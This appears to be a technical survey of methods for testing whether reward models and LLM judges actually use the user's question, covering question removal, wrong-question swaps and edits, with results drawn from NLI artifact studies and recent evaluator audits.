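# Testing whether AI evaluators use the question: removed, swapped, edited and reworded prompts

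## How an evaluator can score answers without using the question

Language model developers generate far more answers than people could grade, so they use other models for much of the grading. An evaluator is any model that scores an answer or compares several. It reads the question, often called the prompt, which includes everything the user asked, any constraints, and earlier turns of the conversation. It should then judge each answer as a reply to that question. Some evaluators with excellent benchmark results rely mostly on the answer instead. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this for current reward models.

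### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model assigns a score, $r(x, y)$, to an answer $y$ to a question $x$. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a score (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). They then train it on records of which answers people or other models judged better. An LLM judge is a general language model that follows written instructions to rate an answer or choose between answers, and it needs no preference training of its own. Some reward models now work more like LLM judges. *GRAM* (2025) describes "generative" reward models, which are language models that output a label for the better of two answers.

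An auditor testing an LLM judge has to distinguish the judge instructions, which tell the model how to evaluate, from the user's question. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces a prompt whose instructions tell the judge to compare two answers impartially on points such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, not to favour an answer for its length or position, and to give its verdict in a fixed format. The user's question has its own slot, followed by the two answers. A test of whether the judge uses the question changes the contents of that slot and leaves the judge instructions unchanged.

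Evaluators have several uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy (the model that writes the answers) learns to write answers that score higher. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to one question and the developer keeps the one with the top score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data. LLM judges can supply training feedback too, and developers use them to compare finished models.

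The usual check on an evaluator is its accuracy on triplets of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The evaluator passes an item if it scores the preferred answer higher. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses eight benchmarks of this form. RewardBench 2 is harder because it sets one good answer against three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The benchmark score is useful because it tracks how well a model selects answers. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between this score and the quality of the answers each model picked in best-of-16 sampling.

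But every item compares answers to one question, and no item shows the same answers again under another, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how much the question contributed. Two parts of RewardBench 2 come closer to testing this. In one, the question includes a constraint, such as answering without the letter u, and only one of the four answers meets it. The top-ranked reward model, from the Skywork family, scored 66.3% on this part, against 84.1% overall. That could reflect neglect of the question or difficulty in checking the constraint. In the other part, called Focus, the rejected answers were written for slightly altered versions of the question, and the same model scored 98.4%. This looks like good evidence that the model uses the question, unless answers to altered questions also differ from ordinary ones in ways that are visible without the question, which can only be tested by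 removing it.

### Why the training loss permits it

Most reward models learn from a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$ and beats competitor $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the next step, which is to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same question, the probability becomes

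$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.13 when the gap is 2 in the right direction, and 2.13 when it is 2 in the wrong direction.

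The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of answers to the same question. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that adding a constant to every score under one question therefore doesn't change the loss, so scores under different questions need not share a scale. This complicates any test that compares raw scores across questions.

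The loss also doesn't depend on where the gap between the two scores comes from. Mao and colleagues observe that the space of possible answers is far larger than any dataset, so different training pairs typically contain different answers. Suppose a reward model ignores the question $x$ and scores only the answer $y$, so that $r(x,y) = g(y)$. The first training pair requires $g(a) > g(b)$, and the second requires $g(c) > g(d)$. These requirements don't conflict because the pairs contain different answers. Some function $g$ therefore satisfies all of them, and multiplying it by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

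A collision needs the same answers to come back under another question with the preference reversed. If $a$ beats $b$ under one question and $b$ beats $a$ under another, a question-blind model with gap $d = g(a) - g(b)$ pays

$$\log(1+e^{-d}) + \log(1+e^{d}) \;\geq\; 2\log 2$$

for the two pairs together. That is 0.69 per pair, the price of a coin flip, and the model can do better only by reading the question. (More exactly, a question-blind model can fit any dataset in which the preferences never form a loop among the answers.)

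Scoring answers without the question often works on new pairs too, because preferred answers tend to share features. Mao and colleagues built a training set in which the preferred answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. A rule that only gives the longer answer a fixed advantage of $\log 4$, about 1.39, lowers the loss on such data from 0.69 to 0.50 and picks the preferred answer 80% of the time, on new pairs as well as old. When the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on this set, the part of the reward gap that depends on the answers alone grew much faster than the part that depends on the question.

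They also added collisions to the data. They copied a random half of the pairs, ended each copied question with a request for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever suited the originally rejected answer, and reversed the label. Ordinary training on the original pairs and the copies still produced a model in which the answers dominated the gap. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, against 52.0% for a model trained only on the original pairs. The model was small and the edit was artificial, but the result suggests that adding a few contradictory pairs does not guarantee that a model will use the question.

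Other losses besides Bradley-Terry can also let a reward model score answers without using the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models for mathematics that learn from solutions labeled correct or incorrect, rather than from pairs. Deleting the question changed those models' scores less than deleting half of the solution did. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question, so a model's scores may hardly change when the question is missing but still change when it contradicts the answer. The argument from the loss does not cover LLM judges that had no preference training for the role, so whether they use the question has to be measured.

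Broken code or a false date makes an answer poor for almost any question, and many answers restate the question in their first line. An evaluator that never saw the question would therefore be right fairly often for good reasons, so beating chance doesn't prove that it is faulty.

### Changing only the question

A counterfactual test holds the answers fixed, changes only the question, and compares the evaluator's outputs. For a reward model and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the tester compares the gap $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ under the original question $x$ with the gap under the changed question $x'$. For an LLM judge, the tester compares the choices or ratings it gives under each question. Since only the question differs, any change in the output beyond the noise floor (the variation that appears when the input stays the same) comes from the question. Tests that edit the answer don't show whether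 the model used the question. *DynaCF* (2026), for instance, keeps the question and the rejected answer but neutralises the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred one, which measures reliance on surface features.

An evaluator should change its verdict when an edit to the question changes which answer is best, and keep it when the edit doesn't, as with a paraphrase. It can therefore err by keeping a verdict it should change or by changing one it should keep.

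An evaluator may give the same verdict after the question changes, even when the change should alter it. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe for four, and the evaluator prefers a chicken curry to a lentil stew. The user then adds that all the guests are vegetarian, and the evaluator still prefers the curry. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) report real cases like this in *Lost in the Context*. They took conversations in which a reward model had rightly given an answer a high score, rewrote the key parts by hand so that the answer no longer fit, and found that the score stayed high. These cases were hand-picked, so they are little evidence of how common the fault is. They also rely on single scores, which have no common scale across questions. It would be stronger evidence if the gap between two answers' scores stayed the same when it should have changed.

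An evaluator's score can also change when it should stay the same. Demir and colleagues give the example of a request for cooking instructions, where the user's race should make no difference to the answer. They used a Skywork reward model to score identical answers under pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. The score was higher under the "white" prompt than under the "black" one for 69.0% of answers, and higher under the "male" prompt than under the "female" one for 73.8%. The average shift was about 0.24 points in both comparisons.

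Most of that shift doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt compare, because it raises all their scores together. The rest changes the gaps between them. When the reward model scored answers under the white prompt instead of the black one, answers the policy had written for the white prompt gained 0.33, while those written for the black prompt gained only 0.15. Swapping the one word therefore moves the gap between two such answers by 0.18 on average, enough to change a 50–50 preference to 54–46 under the Bradley-Terry formula. For gender, the gap moves by 0.29, enough to change it to about 57–43. A policy trained on these scores gets slightly more reward for tailoring its answers to the group.

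The same evaluator can react to a demographic word and miss a dietary restriction, so an auditor needs both kinds of edit. An evaluator that ignores the question would get a perfect score on a rewording test alone, because its verdict doesn't change when the question is paraphrased.

### Precursors in natural language inference

Researchers met the same problem earlier in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The premise corresponds to the question and the hypothesis to the answer. For the Stanford dataset SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

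Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and word pairs. It found the right label for 67.0% of SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. It could do this because the workers wrote each type of hypothesis differently. They often wrote contradictions by adding "nobody" or "no", and entailed sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer. The researchers then split the test set by whether the classifier had labelled each example correctly. One of the strongest inference models of the time, with full access to the premises, scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong.

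Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis beat always guessing the most common label, and on one it beat the best published result for models that also read the premise. On the other four it did no better than guessing, so whether the hypothesis alone reveals the label depends on how people built the dataset. They argued that every report on such a dataset should include this baseline. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) shows that datasets written by language models have the same weakness.

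These baselines are the forerunner of removing the question. Both teams trained a new model on the hypotheses, which measures how well the dataset's labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. Removing the question instead tests an evaluator that is already trained, and measures how it scores answers when it can't see the question.

The next step was to edit the premise so that the correct label changed, which is in effect a verdict-changing edit. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise premises so that each of the two other labels became correct, while the hypothesis stayed word for word the same. BERT, a pretrained language model then close to the state of the art, fell from 90.4% accuracy on the original pairs to 54.3% on the revised ones. A hypothesis-only model fell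 from 69.0% to 15.4%, far below chance. Because that model gives the same output whatever the premise, it gets both revisions wrong for the 69% of pairs it originally got right, and exactly one of the two right for the other 31%. Its expected accuracy on the revised pairs is therefore half of 31%, or 15.5%. BERT scored well above that floor but well below its original accuracy, which suggests that it used the premise, but less than its original score implied.

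In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a general procedure. Experts make small changes to existing test items that usually change the right answer, and a model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets the original and all its variants right. On ten datasets, the models lost between about 5 and 26 points. On DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and the model was consistent on only 39% of the sets. Harder items alone don't explain these drops, because the authors lost only 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where they tested themselves.

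Gardner and colleagues also compare contrast sets with adversarial examples, which change an input so that the model's decision flips although the correct label stays the same. Contrast sets look for the opposite fault, a decision that stays the same although the correct label changes. Adversarial examples are a precursor of the rewording tests. Gardner and colleagues warn that a failure shows that a model departs from the right behaviour near a given item, but a pass cannot confirm that it behaves correctly, because nobody can write out all the neighbouring inputs. This limit applies to every test of this kind.

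Audits of evaluators now apply these ideas through four changes to the question.

| Test | What changes | What a sound evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the question | A blank or a neutral placeholder replaces the question | Lose accuracy where the better answer depends on the question |
| Pairing with the wrong question | A different question takes its place | Score the answer lower than under its own question |
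| Verdict-changing edit | A small detail that makes another answer the better one | Switch to the answer that now fits |
| Verdict-preserving edit | The wording, or a detail with no bearing on the answer | Keep its verdict, apart from the noise floor |

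## Removing the question

The simplest of these tests is to remove the question and have the evaluator score the same answers again. If it still picks the preferred answer nearly as often, it may be making little use of the question, or the test items may not require it. Most of the effort in this test goes into telling these two explanations apart.

### Running the test

An auditor starts with questions for which people or a reliable checker have already ranked the answers, and scores every answer under four conditions:

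- the full question
- no question, so that the user's turn is empty
- one fixed generic instruction in place of every question
- part of the question, with the rest masked or deleted

For the third condition, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used "Please respond." and "Write something." The answers, their order, the judge instructions and the formatting around the question stay the same across conditions. An LLM judge can give different verdicts on identical input, so the auditor also runs the full-question condition twice to measure the noise floor.

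The main result is the response-only accuracy, which is how often the evaluator picks the preferred answer with the question hidden. For a reward model and $N$ pairs of answers, this is

$$A_\varnothing = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(\varnothing, y_i^+) > r(\varnothing, y_i^-)\big],$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the missing question and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The auditor compares it with the accuracy under the full question, $A_{\text{full}}$, and with the 50% that guessing would give. It is worth reporting the number of changed verdicts too, because removing the question can correct some verdicts while it spoils others, and these cancel out in the accuracies. That number also determines the precision of the test. If the verdict changes on 10% of 500 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two accuracies is nearly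 3 points.

When each question has several answers, the auditor can rank them by score with and without the question and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 when the order is the same and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. But the correlation covers the whole list, while best-of-n uses only the top answer, so the quality of the selected answers needs its own measurement. Let $S_1$ be the average quality of a single answer with no selection, and let $S_{\text{full}}$ and $S_\varnothing$ be the quality after selection with and without the question. Then

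$$\frac{S_\varnothing - S_1}{S_{\text{full}} - S_1}$$

is the share of the gain from selection that survives when the question is gone. The plain difference $S_{\text{full}} - S_\varnothing$ can mislead, because it is bound to look small wherever selection adds little in the first place.

### Masking most of a conversation

Dou and colleagues tried partial removal on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They trained a reward model on it, then measured its accuracy on held-out pairs as they deleted more and more of the context (the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message), starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with half of it deleted, and 68.5% with 90% deleted. They concluded that the model had learned a shortcut and often relied mainly on the answer.

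Accuracy fell faster at the end of the curve, which complicates that reading. Removing 90% of the context tokens lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing another 7% lowered it by a further 6.6, to 61.8%. With 97% of the context gone, the model had lost 46% of its advantage over guessing, which gives 50% accuracy.

The position of the relevant text probably explains much of this. Dou and colleagues found that the segments relevant to judging an answer are mostly towards the end of the context, so a cut that starts at the beginning reaches them last. The experiment therefore shows that this model can do well on HH-RLHF with little of the earlier conversation, but not that it can do well with little of the question. An auditor can distinguish these two possibilities by also cutting from the end, or by deleting only the segments that matter for the verdict.

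Earlier turns can still change individual scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the last user turn of each conversation, the final answer's score changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models they scored this way. Some of that change may be common to all answers to the same question, which would leave the verdict unchanged.

Zang (2025) ran a similar masking experiment in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, also with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the input was masked, then dropped sharply. Zang masked the question and answer as one sequence, from front to back, so heavier masking also hid parts of the answer. The result is consistent with Dou and colleagues' conclusion that the reward depends mostly on the last part of the input, but it can't show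 how much of the drop comes from losing the question.

Removing part of the answer can also have little effect on accuracy. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on answers cut to 50% or 40% of their tokens did about as well on RewardBench as models trained on whole answers, and sometimes better. Cutting the answers to a quarter of their length lowered accuracy only slightly more. These results don't mean that reward models ignore answers. Preference data contain a lot of redundancy, so an evaluator can lose much of the question or the answer before its accuracy suffers.

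Like Zang, Dou and colleagues also present attention maps, which show how much weight the model's layers give to each part of the input. Dou and colleagues then propose a training method that increases attention to relevant context. But attention maps are weaker evidence than masking, which changes the input and tests whether the verdict changes. An attention weight shows that a layer read from a position, but not what information it read or whether the score depended on it. In these models, each token's internal state can include information from earlier tokens, so the state at an answer token may already contain information from the question. A model whose last layers attend only to the answer could therefore still be using the question.

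In the attention map in Dou and colleagues' paper, for example, between 60% and 89% of the attention, depending on the layer, goes to two special tokens, one at the start of the input and one between the context and the answer. The second token receives 27% to 40% of the attention, and because it comes before the answer, it can pass on content only from the context. The context as a whole gets at least as much of the remaining attention as the answer in six of the seven groups of layers. This hardly establishes that the model neglects the context, although the context may get less attention per token.

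Dou and colleagues also report that their model attends more to the context when its verdict is right. The weights they print for this comparison are shares of the attention within the context, and they add up to about 1 for both right and wrong verdicts, so they show where in the context the attention went but not how much the context received in total. Zang found that attention rose steadily along the sequence for right verdicts and jumped near the end for wrong ones. This difference could contribute to the errors, or the harder pairs could have a different structure.

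### Removing the question from mathematics problems

Xu and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from their tests, arguing that reward models for mathematics judge whether a solution is coherent and that the question matters little. They tested four models, two from Skywork and two built on Llama 3.1. One of the Llama models is an outcome reward model, which scores a finished solution. The other three are process reward models, which score each step, and Xu and colleagues used the last step's score.

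The researchers removed the question, shuffled the questions so that each solution appeared with a different problem, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. For comparison, they also removed the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

They first measured the absolute change in score, $|r - r^*|$, where $r$ is the original score and $r^*$ is the score after the question or solution is altered. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem and scored them with the smaller Skywork model. Shuffling the questions changed the scores more than removing the questions did, but less than inserting new numbers did. Inserting new numbers had an especially large effect on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Among the cuts to the solution, keeping only the final answer had the largest effect.

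These large score changes mean that the model compares the solution with the question when there is one, so they are poor evidence that the question matters little. A correct solution becomes wrong when the numbers in its question change or when it is attached to another problem, so a sound evaluator *should* change its score a lot in both cases. An absolute change doesn't show whether the score went up or down.

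The rank correlations are more relevant because they compare solutions to the same problem. Xu and colleagues sampled 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions to each problem in the MATH500 and OlympiadBench benchmarks. Of the changes they compared, removing the question preserved the ranking best at every sample size, and the correlation rose with the number of solutions. Removing the first half of each solution disturbed the ranking much more, and shuffling the questions also affected it noticeably.

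They then had each reward model choose among n solutions and checked whether the chosen one was correct. The table shows the average percentage correct over four benchmarks, at the largest n in each setting. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics generated the solutions for the Skywork reward models, and a much weaker one-billion-parameter Llama model generated them for the Llama reward models.

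| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B, n = 16 | Skywork 7B, n = 16 | Llama outcome model, n = 8 | Llama process model, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question, first half of solution removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
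| Question, second half of solution removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues call the effect of removing the question minor, citing a loss of only 0.4 points with the smaller Skywork model. But selection adds just 2.1 points in that setting, because the Qwen model's solutions are already good. Selection can help more in the Llama settings. There, selection with the outcome model raises the score from 24.8 to 35.2 with the question and to 32.2 without it. Removing the question thus cuts the gain by 29%, from 10.4 points to 7.4. On GSM8K alone, the outcome model's selections score 74.7 with the question and 68.6 without it.

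The share of the gain lost without the question ranges from about 6% to about 51% across individual Skywork settings, because the gains are only 1 to 3 points and a few problems can change the result substantially. Pooling the settings gives a steadier figure. Removing the question cuts the combined gain by 23% over the six Skywork settings (two reward models, each with n at 4, 8 and 16) and by 24% over the four Llama settings. So roughly three quarters of the benefit of selection was available from the solutions alone.

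Removing the question hurt the outcome model about as much as removing half of the solution. The last row of the table is stronger evidence that the question matters. With the wrong question, the Llama models' selections were no better than no selection. None of the candidates solves the substituted problem, so a sound evaluator would have little reason to prefer one over another. The question therefore affects these models' selections when it is present, even though they can do fairly well without one.

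### A judge that did better without the question

Hiding the question can also improve an evaluator's accuracy, as Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a study of what information an LLM judge needs. They used 500 pairs of answers from HaluEval QA, a dataset that gives each question a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each of the 1,000 answers three times, and the majority verdict counted.

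They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags and the share of correct answers that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. Hiding the question raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790, although they had predicted before the run that it would fall by at least 0.10.

Almost all of the difference was in false alarms. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers with the question and 20% without it. These rates and the balanced accuracies imply that it caught about 83% of the hallucinated answers with the question and 78% without it.

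Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own idea of the answer and then flag answers that differed from it. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the prompts with and without the question also differed in wording. A cleaner design would run each wording with and without the question, which takes four runs instead of two.

The finding also comes from one judge on one dataset. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents, the same authors tested three judges with and without the question, withholding the documents both times. Adding the question changed their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right, by +0.014, +0.019 and −0.015. These results do not support a general rule that judges do better without the question. But an auditor should look for changes in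 both directions, since a verdict can depend heavily on the question and be less accurate as a result.

On HaluEval QA, the judge reached 0.790 without the question or the background knowledge needed to check the answer, and 0.852 with both. Since the difference is small, many of the hallucinations must be detectable from the answer alone, either because they contain statements the judge can recognize as false or because they are written differently from the correct answers.

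### Separating the evaluator from the dataset

The main confound in this test is that a response can repeat much of the question. High accuracy on responses alone may therefore reflect the dataset rather than the evaluator. For example, a worked math solution that begins "Anna had 12 apples and gave away 5, so she has 12 − 5 left" contains nearly everything in the problem, so deleting the question removes very little information. An evaluator can still check the arithmetic.

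Other kinds of answers also carry traces of their questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of variation in scores that lies between questions rather than between answers to the same question. For six reward models on the HelpSteer2 dataset, this share was 0.34 to 0.64 with the real questions. It was still 0.44 to 0.59 when every answer came with the same generic instruction, so answers to the same question still got similar scores even though the models could not see the question.

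A little algebra shows why the drop in accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Let $s$ be the share of test items on which the question decides which answer is better, and let $a$ be the evaluator's accuracy on those items when it can see the question. Assume that without the question it can only guess on them, and that its accuracy on the other items stays the same. Then

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_\varnothing = s\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

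If the question decides 20% of the items, even a perfect evaluator loses only 10 points when the question is removed. In Dou and colleagues' test, removing 90% of the context caused a drop of 3.5 points. That drop could come from a perfect evaluator if the missing text decides 7% of the items. It could also come from an evaluator barely better than chance, one that gets 60% of the affected items right, if the missing text decides 35% of the items.

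To tell them apart, the auditor needs some idea of $s$. One control is to train a new model on the same kind of data without the questions, as Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues did for natural language inference, and test it on held-out pairs. If its accuracy is close to the evaluator's with the full question, the dataset can't show much about whether the evaluator uses questions. The new model should be about as large as the evaluator, since a weaker one would miss patterns that the evaluator can pick up. Even if the new model scores well, the evaluator may not rely on the same patterns, because it may have learned from other data.

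Another control is to show people only the answers and ask which is better, with "can't tell" as an option, then show them the question and ask again. The items where they couldn't tell or changed their minds give a fairly direct estimate of $s$. If people pick the preferred answer 70% of the time without the question, a response-only accuracy of 70% does not indicate a fault. People may miss regularities that a model can exploit, such as small differences in length between preferred and rejected answers, so this control works best alongside the trained model.

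The most useful control is to test on items where the correct verdict depends on the question. In the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), each prompt expresses a preference and the evaluator has to choose the one of four answers that fits it, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The correct answers could still share some feature that is visible without the prompt, so response-only accuracy is worth measuring on these items too.

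An auditor who builds a new set can rule out such leaks by writing four questions for the same four answers, with a different answer best for each question. An evaluator that ignores the question picks the same answer every time, so it is right exactly once in four. Any accuracy above 25% has to come from using the question, apart from sampling error when the evaluator's output is noisy.

### An empty question is unusual input

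Even with better items, removing the question gives the evaluator an unfamiliar kind of input. Preference data normally pair each answer with a question, so an evaluator has had little or no training on answers alone. Its accuracy may fall for that reason rather than because it has lost information it was using.

Reward models can be sensitive to the form of their input. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the special token that marks the end of the text, but left the text itself unchanged, the penalty for an answer placed under the wrong question shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use such a token. An auditor who deletes the formatting around the question along with the question may therefore be measuring the effect of the formatting.

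A generic instruction keeps the input closer to normal. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested one on HelpSteer, another set of rated answers, by comparing each evaluator's average score for each question with the average human rating. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real questions, and between −0.03 and 0.15 when the same generic instruction replaced every question. The evaluators had lost nearly all of their ability to tell which questions had received better answers. Pairwise accuracy misses this loss because it only compares answers to the same question, but the loss matters to a developer who filters a dataset by score across many questions.

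The authors caution that the generic instruction may be unfamiliar input, since an answer about tax law is an odd reply to "Please respond." An LLM judge's instructions also usually refer to a question, so the judge may treat an empty slot as a mistake. A short note that the question has been withheld avoids this, provided that the auditor also runs the judge with the real question under the same revised instructions. For either kind of evaluator, an auditor can guard against these problems by trying an empty question and at least two generic instructions. If the accuracies differ by several points, the measured effect of removing the question is uncertain by at least that much.

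## Pairing answers with the wrong question

The swap test replaces the question with a real one that belongs to a different answer. The input keeps its usual form, but the answer no longer responds to the question, so a sound evaluator should score it much lower. Xu and colleagues made this kind of swap when they shuffled mathematics problems.

### Running the test

1. Score every answer under its own question and compute the standard deviation $s$ of these scores.
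2. Choose $K$ substitute questions for each answer, leaving out questions from the same conversation, which the answer might happen to fit.
3. Score the answer again under each substitute, with the same judge instructions and formatting.
4. Subtract the average substitute score from the original score, average this drop over all answers, and divide by $s$. The result is the mismatch penalty.
5. Find the share of answers that score higher under their own question than under every substitute. This is the own-question win rate.

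For $N$ answers $y_i$ with their own questions $x_i$ and substitutes $x'_{i1}, \dots, x'_{iK}$,

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{Ns}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[r(x_i,y_i)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x'_{ik},y_i)\Big],$$

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i) > \max_k r(x'_{ik},y_i)\big].$$

If the scores didn't depend on whether the question and answer match, each of the $K+1$ questions would score highest equally often, so the correct question would score highest by chance $1/(K+1)$ of the time, or 1 in 5 with four substitutes. An evaluator that ignores the question gives the answer the same score whichever question it is paired with, so the auditor needs a rule for ties. Ties are common with LLM judges that return whole-number ratings.

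Suppose the answer is "Trim the stems, stand the basil in a glass of water and keep it out of the fridge." An imaginary reward model scores it under five questions:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How do I keep cut basil fresh? (its own) | 4 |
| What caused the stock market crash of 1929? | −3 |
| Write a Python function that reverses a string. | −4 |
| How do I get red wine out of a carpet? | −2 |
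| How do I grow basil from seed? | 1 |

The four substitute scores average −2, so the drop is 6 points. If $s$ is 2.5 over the whole test set, this answer's penalty is 2.4 standard deviations. It also counts as a win, because 4 is higher than all four substitute scores.

The drops that make up this average differ greatly. The answer loses 8 points when paired with the Python question but only 3 with the one about growing basil. An evaluator that only checked whether "basil" appears in both question and answer would reject the first three substitutes but could not reject the last.

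### Choosing the substitutes

Randomly chosen questions are the easiest substitutes for an evaluator to detect. They expose an evaluator that ignores the question altogether, but they usually differ from the original in topic, vocabulary, length and format, and an evaluator can pass by noticing any one of these differences. Topic overlap is the most serious shortcut, because nearly every answer shares words with its own question.

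When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split single-turn questions into a shorter and a longer half, all seventeen evaluators they compared gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between the halves. If substitute questions are longer than the originals, part of the drop in score could come from length alone, so they also drew random substitutes within 10% of the original's word count.

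An auditor can make topic overlap a weaker clue by swapping in the most similar question from the dataset. To find it, the auditor can compare the questions' words, giving rare words more weight (TF-IDF), or compare their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Both methods work only if the dataset contains similar questions; among a few hundred assorted questions, the closest match to one about basil may be about laundry.

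A large dataset has the opposite problem, since the nearest question may be so close that the answer is right for it too. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, dealt with this by setting a ceiling $\epsilon$ on similarity and taking the nearest question below it:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x'' :\ \text{sim}(x,x'')<\epsilon} \text{sim}(x,x'').$$

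They still checked the resulting items by hand.

The hardest substitutes to detect are new questions on the same subject that ask for something else, such as how to grow basil instead of how to store it. The evaluator can't spot the mismatch from the topic alone, so it has to recognize what the user wants. The auditor has to check that the answer doesn't satisfy the new question. The new questions also have a different author from the originals, which might affect the evaluator's judgment.

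### The Poolwise audit

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested all these substitutes in *Poolwise*, on 519 HelpSteer2 questions with two answers each. They used four substitutes per answer, except for the related tasks, where the language model Qwen3-8B wrote three new questions, so chance is 25%. The table gives penalties in standard deviations for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one much smaller one.

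| Reward model | Random | Same length | Nearest by words | Nearest by embedding | Related task | Win rate, random | Win rate, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
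| URM 8B | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.11 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| DPA Mistral 7B | 3.37 | 3.35 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.66 | 1.75 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

All of these models use the question. Even Tulu-3, which has by far the smallest penalty, gives 88% of answers their highest score when they are paired with their own question. Length hardly matters, since matching it changes no penalty by more than 0.03.

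The nearest substitutes are only slightly harder than random ones. They lower the penalty by at most 13%, and Tulu-3's even rises a little. This is probably due more to the small pool than to the models' skill, because the related tasks are much harder, cutting the penalty by 29% to 48% for every model except Tulu-3. A substantial part of the penalty for a random question therefore comes from its being on an entirely different topic. The win rates barely reflect this because they are already close to 1.

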